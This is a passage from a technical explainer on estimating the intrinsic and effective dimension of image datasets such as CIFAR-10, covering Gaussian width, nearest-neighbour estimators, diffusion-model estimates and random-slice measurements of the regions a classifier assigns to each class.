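The effective dimension of a finite set cannot be much larger than the logarithm of the number of points. To see why, rescale the set so that its diameter is 1. For any pair of points, g·(x − y) is a normal variable with mean 0 and a variance of at most 1, so the probability that it exceeds a positive number u is less than e^(−u²/2). There are fewer than N² ordered pairs, so the expected number of pairs above u is less than N²e^(−u²/2). This number falls to 1 at u² = 4 ln N and shrinks rapidly for larger u. The largest value of g·(x − y) will therefore rarely have a square far above 4 ln N, and

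d(T) ≤ 4 ln N, approximately.

Vershynin sets the result as an exercise, with an unspecified constant in place of the 4. *Gaussian Mean Width and Effective Dimension* (Nobel, 2023) gives an explicit bound that leads to the 4. For N points inside a ball of radius 1, the average of the largest g·(x − y) is at most √(8 ln N). By Jung's theorem, a set of diameter 1 fits inside a ball of radius 1/√2, which reduces the 8 to 4. The definition uses the average square instead of the squared average, which adds at most 1.

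For 5,000 images, the upper bound 4 ln N is about 34. If all 5,000 points were equally far apart, the effective dimension would be about 27. Random static is close to equally spaced, but its most distant pair is somewhat further apart than a typical pair, which lowers its effective dimension to about 24. This is far below static's 3,072 degrees of freedom because 5,000 points are far too few to fill out a ball in that many dimensions.

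Ten times as many images would raise the ceiling by only about 9, and a billion images would have a ceiling of 83. An effective dimension of 3,000 would take more than 10^325 images. Fort and colleagues note that 4.5 is far below the 3,000 or more dimensions of the class regions, but any 5,000 images, the number in a CIFAR-10 class, would have given a figure far below 3,000.

If they calculated the effective rank from the covariance matrix instead, the logarithmic ceiling does not apply. The number of images still limits the result, though less severely. With 5,000 images of static, random fluctuations make the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix about 3.2 times too big, so the effective rank is about 965 instead of 3,072.

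The figure of 4.5 does reflect something about photographs, since 5,000 images of static would have an effective dimension of about 24. But that is a factor of five, not several hundred, and a few unusual images can produce a difference of that size. Adding one all-black and one all-white image to the 5,000 images of static raises the diameter from about 24 to 55.4 but hardly changes the average width. The effective dimension therefore falls from about 24 to about 4.6, close to the figure for cats or trucks.

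Vershynin's measure changes little when every point moves slightly, but a single distant pair can change it greatly because the denominator depends only on the most distant pair. For photographs, the measure's agreement with the participation ratio suggests that the low value comes from a general spread in brightness rather than from one or two odd pictures. The effective dimension alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

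### What the measure is good for

Vershynin introduced the effective dimension mainly to study random projections. Projecting the images onto a random m-dimensional subspace typically multiplies the distance between any two given images by about √(m/D). Vershynin proves that the diameter of the whole set shrinks in the same way, up to constant factors, until m falls to about d(T). For smaller m, the diameter stays near the set's average width over all directions.

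With an effective dimension of 4.5, a CIFAR-10 class keeps about 31% of its diameter when projected to 300 dimensions and about 10% when projected to 30. A solid ball keeps its full diameter under any projection. When the class is projected onto a single random direction, the two images that were furthest apart are typically separated by about 1.8% of their original distance, but the diameter of the whole class is nearly 4% of the original because a different pair of images is now furthest apart.

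Preserving every distance is more demanding than preserving only the diameter. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) takes the difference between each pair of points and rescales it to length 1. The Gaussian width of the resulting set of directions determines how many random coordinates we need. There are fewer than N² directions, so their squared width is at most 4 ln N, or 34 for 5,000 images. With m random coordinates, the relative error in the distances is then at most about √(34/m). One thousand random coordinates would keep all 12.5 million distances within roughly 20% of their correct values, whatever the images show. The bound is useful here because it grows only logarithmically with N and the question concerns only the 5,000 images we have.

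A low effective rank also reduces the number of samples needed to estimate a covariance matrix. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* explains that when the data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, the number needed is of the order of r log D, where r is the dimension of that subspace. With r = 4.5, the effective rank for CIFAR-10, and D = 3,072, this is about 36, times a constant, so 5,000 images are ample even though the matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries. However, the guarantee bounds the error relative to the largest eigenvalue, so the estimate is good for the directions with the most variance but can have large relative errors in the thousands of directions with very little.

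A third use is recovering an unknown signal from a small number of random measurements. In his 2014 tutorial, Vershynin explains that if the signal is known to belong to a set K, the number of measurements needed can drop from the ambient dimension to the order of K's effective dimension. For example, let K be the set of signals of length 1 that have 3,072 values, at most 10 of them nonzero. K does not fit in any flat space of fewer than 3,072 dimensions, but its squared width is of the order of 10 × ln(3,072/10), or about 57.

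In all three applications we want to know how few random measurements or samples are enough, and for that purpose it can be correct to say that a class of photographs has a few dimensions.

### Other quantities with the same name

Several other quantities share the name "effective dimension". In work on covariance matrices it often means the effective rank or a close relative. Even and Massoulié (2021), in *Concentration of Non-Isotropic Random Tensors with Applications to Learning*, define a family of them,

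d_eff(r) = Σ (λᵢ/λ₁)^(1/r)

where r is a whole number. Setting r = 1 gives the effective rank, and larger values of r give more weight to small eigenvalues. For the invented spectrum the result is 3.3 when r = 1 and about 46 when r = 2.

They also report an effective dimension below 3 for the MNIST handwritten digits, which they represent in 712 dimensions. This value is probably low partly because their formulas average the products of raw pixel values without first subtracting the average image. The average image would then account for most of the largest eigenvalue, and the result would not be comparable with an effective rank calculated after subtracting it.

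In ridge regression, a method of fitting a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, the effective dimension is

Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + μ)

where μ is the strength of the penalty. A direction with variance far above μ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with variance far below μ adds almost nothing. The result therefore depends on μ as well as on the data, and it rises towards the rank as μ approaches zero.

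The *statistical dimension* is more closely related to Vershynin's measure. It applies to cones, which are sets of rays from a point. A cone has no finite diameter to divide by, and its statistical dimension is essentially the squared Gaussian width of its directions. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015) describes it as the natural extension of linear dimension to closed convex cones. Fort and colleagues treat the effective and statistical dimensions as the same, but their figure for class regions uses the squared width of the directions in which a region lies from a chosen point, without using the region's diameter. Gordon's theorem connects this squared width to random slices. The ceiling of 4 ln N does not limit their figure, because a region contains infinitely many points.

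## Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension

The measures so far describe how widely a cloud of images spreads. Researchers usually estimate its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways an image can vary, from each image's closest neighbours. A point on a winding curve has neighbours on only two sides, so the number within a short distance grows as it would on a straight line, however many directions the curve bends through.

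### Counting neighbours

Suppose that points lie evenly on a flat d-dimensional set. A d-dimensional ball has a volume proportional to r^d, so the number of points within distance r of a given point is also proportional to r^d:

n(r) ≈ c × r^d

Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. The constant c depends on how densely the points lie, but it cancels when we compare two radii:

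d ≈ ln(n(r₂)/n(r₁)) / ln(r₂/r₁)

The formula does not include the number of pixel values. A smoothly curved set is nearly flat at close range, so the rule also holds for such a set if the radii are small enough.

Counting the points within a fixed radius works poorly in high dimensions, where a small increase in radius can take a ball from empty to containing almost all the data. Most current methods therefore fix the number of neighbours and measure their distances.

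### The maximum-likelihood estimator

The statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel devised the best-known method of this kind. Let T_j(x) be the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Within the ball that reaches out to the k-th neighbour, the other k − 1 neighbours are scattered at random. Each of them has a probability of s^d of lying within a fraction s of the ball's radius, so the logarithm of T_k divided by its distance averages 1/d. The estimate is one divided by the observed average:

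m_k(x) = 1 / [ (1/(k−1)) Σ ln(T_k(x)/T_j(x)) ], with j running from 1 to k − 1

This is the value of d that makes the observed distances most probable, hence the name maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE). Levina and Bickel then averaged m_k(x) over all the images. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that it is better to average the reciprocals 1/m_k(x) and invert the result. With few neighbours, the sum of the logarithms is sometimes close to zero, which makes the local estimate very large. The mean of m_k(x) is d(k−1)/(k−2), which is twice the true dimension for k = 3, while the mean of 1/m_k(x) is exactly 1/d for every k.

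### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, reduced the method to two neighbours. Their estimator, 2NN, uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of the distances to the second and first neighbours. Consider the ball that reaches the first neighbour and the shell between the first and the second. If the density is constant, their volumes are independent random numbers from the same exponential distribution. The shell's volume divided by the ball's is μ^d − 1, and for two such numbers the probability that this quotient exceeds R is 1/(1 + R). The probability that the ratio exceeds μ is therefore μ^(−d), and its cumulative distribution is

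F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The density cancels, so it only needs to be roughly constant out to the second neighbour. Taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − F) = d ln μ. To estimate d, we sort the N observed ratios, use i/N as the value of F for the i-th smallest, plot −ln(1 − i/N) against ln μ, and measure the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin.

We can work out the estimate by hand for five plain grey images with brightness levels 100, 101, 104, 105 and 111. Only brightness differs, so the true dimension is 1. The distance between two images in pixel space is their difference in brightness multiplied by √3,072, a factor that cancels in the ratios.

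| Brightness | Gap to nearest | Gap to second nearest | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 101 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 104 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 105 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.386 |
| 111 | 6 | 7 | 1.167 | 0.154 |

The logarithms average 1.025, so the corrected MLE with k = 2 is 1/1.025 = 0.98. The line through the four smallest ratios has a slope of 0.88. The fit omits the largest ratio because its i/N is 1, which makes the logarithm infinite. Both estimates are close to 1, partly by luck. Levels of 100, 102, 103, 107 and 112 would give 1.66 for the MLE and 1.84 for the slope. The estimators need many images even when the dimension is 1.

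### Values for photographs

Pope and colleagues applied the corrected MLE to whole datasets rather than to each class separately. If classes differ in dimension, as Brown and colleagues found, the resulting estimate combines the dimensions of different classes. The last row of the table is for artificial pictures of dogs with at most two degrees of freedom, which the next subsection describes.

| Images | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
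|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |
| Artificial dogs, two free inputs | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

People usually quote these figures for the intrinsic dimension of photographs, but their rise with k is odd. Pope and colleagues attribute it to a known trade-off, in which a large k includes more distant neighbours and overestimates the dimension, while a small k gives noisier results. But an estimate of 1.1 for a two-dimensional set is almost 50% too low, and random error with thousands of images is only around 1%, which is too small to explain the gap.

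The calculation seems to have corrected the same bias twice. Dividing the sum of logarithms by k − 2 instead of k − 1 is a valid correction for Levina and Bickel's version, which averages the local estimates. Combined with MacKay and Ghahramani's averaging of reciprocals, it makes every result too small by a factor of (k−2)/(k−1), or one half when k = 3. Without that factor, the dog figures become 2.2, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.3, the CIFAR-10 figures become 26, 28, 28 and 27, the MNIST figures all fall between 13 and 15, and the ImageNet figures become 52, 51, 48 and 45. This explanation is a conjecture from the published numbers, but it has some independent support. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) quotes another MLE calculation for MNIST, which gives 13.3 to 14.1 across neighbourhood sizes. If the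 conjecture is right, the best MLE figure for CIFAR-10 is about 27, and the low value of 13 is an artefact of the double correction.

For single classes, Salvatore and colleagues report 2NN estimates of about 20 to 24 on CIFAR-10, with 21 for cats and 23 for trucks, and about 45 for LSUN scenes. Huang and colleagues obtain 26 for CIFAR-10 cats, also with 2NN. The difference may arise because Huang and colleagues discard the largest tenth of the ratios before fitting the line, as Facco and colleagues recommend, while Salvatore and colleagues discard only the largest ratio. Pope and colleagues get only 11 for the whole of CIFAR-10 with 2NN, less than the 15 they get for handwritten digits, and conclude that the method is unreliable for images. The reason for their low value is unclear.

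Every 2NN value for a single class is at least double that class's participation ratio. The distance between near neighbours depends much more than the participation ratio does on directions in which photographs vary only slightly, because two similar photographs usually have similar overall brightness and differ in many small ways.

### Images with a known number of free inputs

Pope and colleagues tested the MLE on realistic pictures from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture of a chosen ImageNet class. They fixed most of the inputs at zero and let the rest vary. The network's operations cannot raise the dimension of a set, so the resulting pictures have at most as many degrees of freedom as there are free inputs.

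With ten free inputs, the estimates for basenjis, a breed of dog, settled near 10. For some other classes, such as soap bubbles and coffee, they stayed below 10. The paper's suggested explanation is that the coffee pictures do not use all ten inputs. In a wider test on 10,000 basenji pictures, the estimates at k = 20 were 5.5 for 4 free inputs and 11.8 for 8, although the dimension cannot exceed the number of free inputs. A likely cause is curvature, since the sheet of pictures bends so much between one picture and the next that neighbours seem to lie in extra directions. For 32, 64 and 128 free inputs, the estimates were 27.9, 31.9 and 31.3.

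With 10,000 BigGAN pictures, the estimates levelled off at about 31 and were about the same for 64 free inputs as for 128. The estimates for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are in the same range or just above it. BigGAN may not make full use of 128 inputs, so some of the levelling off could reflect the true dimension of its pictures. Even so, an estimate of about 30 for real photographs is compatible with a true dimension several times higher.

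The estimates do rise when the dimension of the data increases. Pope and colleagues added random noise with between 256 and 2,560 degrees of freedom to CIFAR-10 images, and the estimates at k = 5 rose steadily from 28 to 197. For pictures of letters in various fonts, the estimate rose from 3.2 to 9.4 as they successively allowed the letters to vary in size, position, angle and slant.

### Dimension and the number of training images

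Pope and colleagues used the same artificial pictures to test whether intrinsic dimension determines how many examples a network needs. They trained networks to tell basenjis from beagles, using 32 by 32 pictures with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. With more free inputs, the network needed more training pictures to reach a given error on new ones. Resizing the pictures with 128 free inputs to widths from 16 to 256 pixels made almost no difference. The resizing only repeated or dropped pixels, so the experiment does not cover larger photographs that contain more detail.

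Results on real images were less consistent. For pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, datasets with higher estimates generally needed more examples, but the curves crossed when training sets were small. SVHN and CIFAR-10 were also closer together than expected from their estimates.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, found a larger exception. They trained six networks on four ordinary image datasets and seven sets of medical scans, with 500 to 1,750 training images each. Error rose with estimated dimension within each group, but far more steeply for the scans. Networks did much worse on scans than on ordinary images with a similar dimension and the same number of examples. Konz and Mazurowski attribute this to scans that look almost identical but have different labels, because a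 small tumour changes the diagnosis. By their measure, labels change about 2.5 times as sharply between similar medical images as between similar ordinary ones. How hard a dataset is to learn therefore depends on how close together its classes lie, as well as on its intrinsic dimension.

### Too few images

All these estimators assume that an image's nearest neighbours are close to it, which is not true in high dimensions. In d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour among N images shrinks only as N^(−1/d), a rule that Konz and Mazurowski also use. Halving that distance in 20 dimensions takes about a million (2^20) times as many images.

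For methods that count pairs of points, there is a simple limit. N points form about N²/2 pairs, and the fraction of pairs closer than r, in a set of size R, is roughly (r/R)^d. To find even one such pair, we need

d ≤ 2 ln N / ln(R/r), approximately

The physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle published this limit in 1992. If "close" means within a tenth of the set's size, the 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class are too few to estimate a dimension above about 7. The MLE and 2NN can return higher values because they use the nearest neighbours however far away they are. In a 25-dimensional ball with 5,000 evenly scattered points, the nearest neighbour of the central point is typically 70% of the way to the edge.

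Neighbourhoods this large extend past the edge of the set, where there are no points, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d and the estimate is too low. For 5,000 images of random static, 2NN would estimate a dimension of about 350, when the true dimension is 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their 2NN values for class regions (covered in the next section) as lower bounds. They consider the samples of photographs large enough for a reliable estimate.

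Tests on sets of known dimension suggest that photographs are affected too. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, drew 2,500 points from spheres of dimension 10 to 40. The MLE and 2NN both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew with the dimension. Their estimator, L2N2, averages −ln(ln μ) over the data. For large samples this average approaches ln d + 0.577, whatever the density of the points. For small samples they calibrate the formula once, on points from a normal distribution, and reuse the result. L2N2 recovered the dimension of the spheres. On 24 standard test shapes with 2,500 points each, its average error was 10.0%, compared with 11.0% for 2NN and 16.0% for the MLE. It also gave higher values than 2NN for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

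The MLE, 2NN and L2N2 use only distances. Huang and colleagues build on DANCo, an older method that also uses the angles between the directions from an image to its neighbours. Random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, so the spread of the angles depends on d. DANCo simulates as many points as there are in the data from a solid ball of each candidate dimension, measures their distances and angles in the same way, and picks the candidate that best matches the data. The simulated points are as sparse as the data, so much of the bias cancels.

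The table gives their results for five classes of images. Each range covers two ways of measuring distance.

| Class | 2NN | Calibrated, with average angle | Calibrated, without average angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit 7 | 12 | 14 | 14–15 |
| CIFAR-10 bird | 26 | 16–19 | 33–34 |
| CIFAR-10 cat | 26 | 18–21 | 32–33 |
| ImageNet koala | 31 | 21–25 | 39–45 |
| ImageNet butterfly | 36 | 22–28 | 55–59 |

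The right-hand column is probably the better guide for photographs, for a reason that has to do with contrast.

### Uneven density and contrast

High-contrast photographs lie far from the class average and low-contrast ones lie close to it, so the cloud of images is dense in the middle and sparse outside. A high-contrast photograph tends to have low-contrast ones as its nearest neighbours, which all lie in roughly the same direction from it. The average angle between neighbours was 51 to 54 degrees for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classes, smaller than in any of the simulated balls. Matching this average angle therefore lowers the dimension estimate.

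To check this explanation, Huang and colleagues made artificial data with a true dimension of 70 and gave each point a random contrast. The version that matches the average angle estimated the dimension at 22.8, and the version that ignores the angle estimated it at 66.7. When they removed the contrast differences, the angle-matching version estimated 71.9.

They also rescaled the koala photographs to equal brightness and contrast. Although this removes two ways the images can vary, both calibrated estimates rose, one from 25 to 72 and the other from 45 to 70. An estimate for photographs therefore depends heavily on preparation that leaves the animals recognisable.

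Uneven density can also distort 2NN estimates if the data contain extreme points. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 6.05 for a 20-dimensional cloud with many distant outliers. After they discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios, the estimate rose to 22.16.

### Noise and scale

Adding more images reduces the bias from sparse data but makes the estimate more sensitive to small random variations. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat sheet and shifted them slightly at random in 20 other directions. 2NN gave 2, the dimension of the sheet, when it used about 1,000 of the points. With more points, the estimate rose because neighbours were close enough together for the random shifts to matter. Both estimates are right, since the data are two-dimensional at larger scales and have more dimensions at the scale of the shifts.

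Their remedy is to repeat the estimate on random subsets of many sizes and look for a range where it stays constant. For 1,032 handwritten 2s, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images. It was higher for the full set, which they attributed to noise. For pictures of a face with three degrees of freedom, it levelled off at 3.5.

Estimates can instead use more distant neighbours, which are less sensitive to small disturbances. Huang and colleagues compared the fifth and tenth neighbours instead of starting from the first. When the noise was 40% as large as the typical distance between neighbours, this cut the average error on test shapes from 27.7% to 17.6%, but on clean data it made the error slightly larger. Ong and colleagues consider the problem partly ill-defined, because a set with noise in every direction has the full ambient dimension.

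Some researchers use only comparisons between dimension estimates. *3L-D* (2026), a collection of low-light photographs, includes estimates for each level of illumination, and its analysis relies on the changes between levels instead of the absolute values.

Better test cases would help in evaluating these estimators. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) generate families of 64 by 64 pictures with known degrees of freedom. One family shows simple shapes that vary in size, angle and position (four dimensions), and another shows photographed objects that vary in two angles and in size (three). Because the pictures form a dense grid, it is possible to calculate how sharply each family curves and how close its folds come to one another. These properties determine how near neighbours must be for the estimators to work. The approach is practical only up to four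 or five dimensions, and Koulakis and Seibold have not yet used it to test neighbour-based estimators.

### Estimates from image generators

A different kind of estimate uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. If an image lies on a thin sheet in pixel space and we add a little noise to it, the network's correction points back to the sheet, at right angles to it. Over many samples of noise, the corrections cover the D − d independent directions at right angles to the sheet. Subtracting the number of these directions from D gives the sheet's dimension at that image.

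*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced this method and reports that it beats neighbour-based estimators on high-dimensional data sets of known dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the method's estimates for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. The MLE gives about 14 for the same images, which the 2025 paper considers a severe underestimate.

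Both sides have checked their estimates with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a small number of units and then reconstructs them. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* found that autoencoder results matched its estimates. Ong and colleagues found that adding units beyond their much lower estimate did not improve the reconstruction of digits. However, they tried only 13 to 31 units, so they could not have detected a slow improvement that continued past 100 units.

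Scale probably explains much of the disagreement. Nearest-neighbour estimates compare images that differ in many pixels, since the nearest neighbour of a handwritten 9 is a 9 that somebody else wrote. The diffusion method uses faint noise, so it counts tiny variations, such as the exact grey levels along the edge of a stroke. Its results also depend on where the count stops, because the corrections fade gradually. *Losing dimensions* (2024) looks for the cut-off only beyond the 100th direction for handwritten digits and beyond the 1,000th for CIFAR-10. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) replaces the count with the stable rank, which never exceeds the true count. This can only lower the number of directions that leave the sheet, and so raise the estimated dimension.

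### Do the estimates support the manifold hypothesis?

Low estimates are weak evidence that photographs lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because the same estimators also give low values for clouds that fill every dimension. If we drew 5,000 points from a normal distribution with the invented spectrum from the section on component counts, the cloud would have an intrinsic dimension of 3,072, but 2NN would give about 60. A steeper spectrum, closer to that of photographs, would give a lower estimate. A value of 20 to 35 for a CIFAR-10 class therefore shows that photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, which the covariance spectrum already showed, but it does not establish that they lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Researchers still often cite low estimates as evidence of one, and *3L-D* draws this conclusion even though its analysis does not rely on the absolute values.

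*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) proposes an alternative model in which nearby pixels depend on each other but distant ones can be independent. Small patches may then lie close to a low-dimensional surface while whole images do not, because each distant part adds its own degrees of freedom. Under this model, the dimension should grow roughly in proportion to the area a photograph covers at a fixed level of detail. Neighbour-based estimates grow much more slowly, from a little over 20 for CIFAR-10 to about 45 for LSUN, whose images are far larger. But sparse sampling flattens these estimates in the range where the two models' predictions would differ, so the estimates can't be used to choose between the models.

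The denoising study described earlier gives the most direct evidence against a single low-dimensional manifold, because the number of free directions varied greatly from image to image. Memorisation of the training pictures is unlikely to explain this result, since separate networks trained on non-overlapping sets of photographs assigned almost the same probability to a given image. For CIFAR-10 classes, a nearest-neighbour estimate of 20 to 35 is best read as the number of directions in which images vary appreciably at the distance between a photograph and its nearest neighbour among a few thousand.

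## Measuring the region a network assigns to a class

The region of pixel space that a trained network assigns to a class strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, so any figure below 3,072 measures the region's size in some looser sense. Two studies have measured this size. Fort and colleagues cut pixel space with random flat slices and find how many dimensions a slice needs before it contains an image that the network assigns to the class. Salvatore and colleagues collect up to a million images from the region and apply the participation ratio (PR) and the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (2NN) to them.

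### Cutting pixel space with random slices

In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always meets a random plane but almost never meets another random line. In general, a flat set of n dimensions and a random flat slice of d dimensions meet in a D-dimensional space if n + d is at least D. To measure the dimension of a hidden flat set, we can therefore cut the space with random slices of increasing dimension, find the dimension d* at which they begin to hit the set, and report D − d*.

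Slices that are slightly too small come close. If a slice passes through a point at distance L from the hidden set, the shortest remaining gap between the slice and the set is typically

L × √(1 − d/(D − n))

For a hidden set of 3,000 dimensions in CIFAR-10's pixel space, the gap is 71% of L with a 36-dimensional slice, 12% with a 71-dimensional slice, and zero with a 72-dimensional slice. Fort and colleagues derived the same dependence on d and confirmed it with simulated flat sets.

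To apply this to a class region, they search each slice for an image of the class. They start from a training photograph X₀ of some other class and draw d random patterns v₁ to v_d, all at right angles to one another. Every image in the slice then has the form

X = X₀ + θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θ_d v_d

The search changes a starting image by adding or subtracting d fixed patterns, each in an adjustable amount. All the amounts start at zero. The Adam optimisation algorithm then adjusts them to raise the network's confidence in the target class, and the search records the highest confidence it reaches. With one pattern the confidence usually stays low, and with 3,072 the search can produce any image.

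They repeat the search ten times for each value of d, with new patterns and a new starting photograph each time. To the results they fit an S-shaped curve,

p(d) = A + B / (1 + (C/d)^(1/s))

where A is the confidence that even a tiny slice reaches, A + B is the ceiling, C is the midpoint and s sets how gradual the rise is. The *cutting dimension* d* is the value of d at which this curve crosses a chosen threshold, usually 50%. It marks where a typical search succeeds, so some smaller slices also contain an image of the class and some larger ones yield none.

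### Gordon's theorem

A class region is not flat, so it needs a different rule from the one for flat sets. A ball, for example, has all 3,072 dimensions, yet a random line will usually miss it. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to looking in a random direction at night and hoping to see the moon, which is more likely the closer the moon is. They developed the theory for a different search, in which a network's weights can move only within a random slice during training and the target is the set of weights with low error.

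We draw an arrow of length 1 from X₀ towards every point of the region. The tips of these arrows form a set S on the unit sphere around X₀. A slice through X₀ contains a point of the region exactly when it contains one of the arrows, so we can work with S instead of the region. The Gaussian width w(S) measures how much of the sphere S spans.

The mathematician Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988 that a random slice is likely to miss S if the slice is small enough. Vershynin (2026), in *Deviations of Random Matrices on Sets*, calls this the escape theorem. If the slice has d dimensions and k = D − d, then

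P(miss) ≥ 1 − 3.5 × exp(−(√k − w(S))² / 18)

provided that w(S) is less than √k. (The exact version has k/√(k+1) in place of √k, a negligible difference here.) The probability of a miss is close to 1 when w(S)² is well below D − d. The squared width thus plays the part that n played for flat sets, and for a flat set of n dimensions it does come out at about n. Fort and colleagues accordingly define the effective dimension of a class region as w(S)² and estimate it as D − d*.

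The theorem alone does not justify a figure of 3,000, because its constants are loose. If half of all 72-dimensional slices contain an image of the class, the inequality implies only that w(S)² is at least about 2,390. If w(S)² is above about 2,570, the lower bound on the probability of a miss is negative even for the smallest slices, so it rules nothing out.

Sharper results exist for convex cones, which are bundles of directions with no dents or gaps. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, work with the statistical dimension of a cone,

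δ(C) = E (sup g·y)²

where g is a random Gaussian vector and y ranges over the points of the cone that are at most a distance of 1 from its tip. It differs from the squared width by at most 1, and for a flat subspace it equals the ordinary dimension. They prove that two randomly rotated convex cones are likely to share a direction if their statistical dimensions add up to more than D, and unlikely to if the sum is less. The switch happens over a range of the order of √D, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. In their simulations the 50% point fell almost exactly where the statistical dimension put it. For a convex cone, then, 3,072 − 72 = 3,000 is a good central estimate, and even their worst-case bound guarantees about 2,770.

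### A cone of 81 degrees

A circular cone makes the figure of 3,000 easier to picture. Its statistical dimension has a simple formula, which we can derive from the slices themselves. Take a cone with its tip at X₀ and a half-angle θ between its axis and its side. Among all the directions in a random d-dimensional slice, the one closest to the axis typically makes an angle with it whose cosine is √(d/D). The slice enters the cone once this cosine reaches cos θ, which happens at d = D cos²θ. The dimension D − d* is therefore

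D sin²θ

Amelunxen and colleagues prove that this is correct to within about one dimension. The table gives the values for CIFAR-10's pixel space and the share of directions from X₀ that lie inside each cone.

| Half-angle of the cone | Statistical dimension | Share of random directions inside |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 768 | 10^−927 |
| 45° | 1,536 | 10^−464 |
| 60° | 2,304 | 10^−194 |
| 81° | 3,000 | 10^−17 |
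| 90° (half of all space) | about 3,072 | 1/2 |

A class region with a dimension of 3,000 is thus as easy to hit as a cone that opens to 81 degrees on every side of its axis, which is almost a half-space. Even so, only about one random direction in 10^17 points into the cone, because nearly all directions in a space this large are within a few degrees of a right angle to any given axis. Random sampling would therefore almost never find the region, while a search with 72 adjustable parameters does.

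The measure also mixes size with distance, so a nearby ball and a distant slab can have the same score. A ball of radius r whose centre is at distance R from X₀ fills a cone with sin θ = r/R. To score 3,000, the ball's radius must be 98.8% of the distance to its centre, which puts X₀ just outside its surface. A flat slab that extends indefinitely in 3,000 directions and is very thin in the other 72 would also score 3,000, however far it was from X₀.

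Larsen and colleagues found that lower-dimensional slices were enough to reach a given high accuracy when the starting weights had already been through 4, 8 or 16 steps of ordinary training, presumably because those weights were closer to the low-error set. For class regions, Fort and colleagues start each search from a new photograph and average over the searches. They report that starting points from other distributions made no difference.

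### Which way the errors go

One reason D − d* is too low as an estimate of w(S)² is that the search may fail to find an image of the class in a slice that contains one, because the confidence can have local peaks where the optimisation gets stuck. Running the network on a found image confirms a success, but a failed search doesn't prove that the slice contains no image of the class. Larsen and colleagues therefore treat the observed success rate as a lower bound on the true rate. Missed images raise d* and lower the reported dimension.

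The other source is the shape of the region. Gordon's theorem guarantees that small slices miss the region, not that large ones hit it. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* states a threshold that covers both cases for spherically convex sets (the directions inside a convex cone). For any other set S, a large enough slice is sure to hit the convex hull of S on the sphere, but it may miss S itself, which can be much smaller.

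An extreme case is the set of 6,144 points at distance 1 from X₀ along the pixel axes, in both directions. Its squared width is about 14, but a random slice with fewer than 3,072 dimensions will miss every point, so D − d* is 0. A class region made of many separate pieces could have a smaller gap of the same kind, with a squared width higher than the slices indicate.

The handling of pixel values has the opposite effect. Fort and colleagues define class regions over all of D-dimensional space rather than the cube of valid images, and the search they describe has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Such a step would limit the score whenever some pixel values in X₀ are already at 0 or 1, because each of those values can move in only one direction. If s of the D = 3,072 values are at these limits, the whole cube, viewed from X₀, fills a cone of statistical dimension D − s/2, by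 a formula of Amelunxen and colleagues. No class region inside the cube could then score above 1,536 from an all-black image, or above 3,000 from a photograph with 144 saturated values, which is under 5% of the total.

If pixel values are unbounded, even a linear classifier has a reported dimension above 3,000. Such a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, and its confidence in "cat" approaches 100% along any direction in which the cat score rises relative to all nine others. A nine-dimensional cutting plane always contains such a direction unless the weights are degenerate. The cutting dimension is therefore at most 9 and the reported dimension at least 3,063, even for an untrained classifier with random weights. A dimension of about 3,000 is thus close to what any smoothly varying division of an unbounded space among ten classes would give.

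### What the slices found

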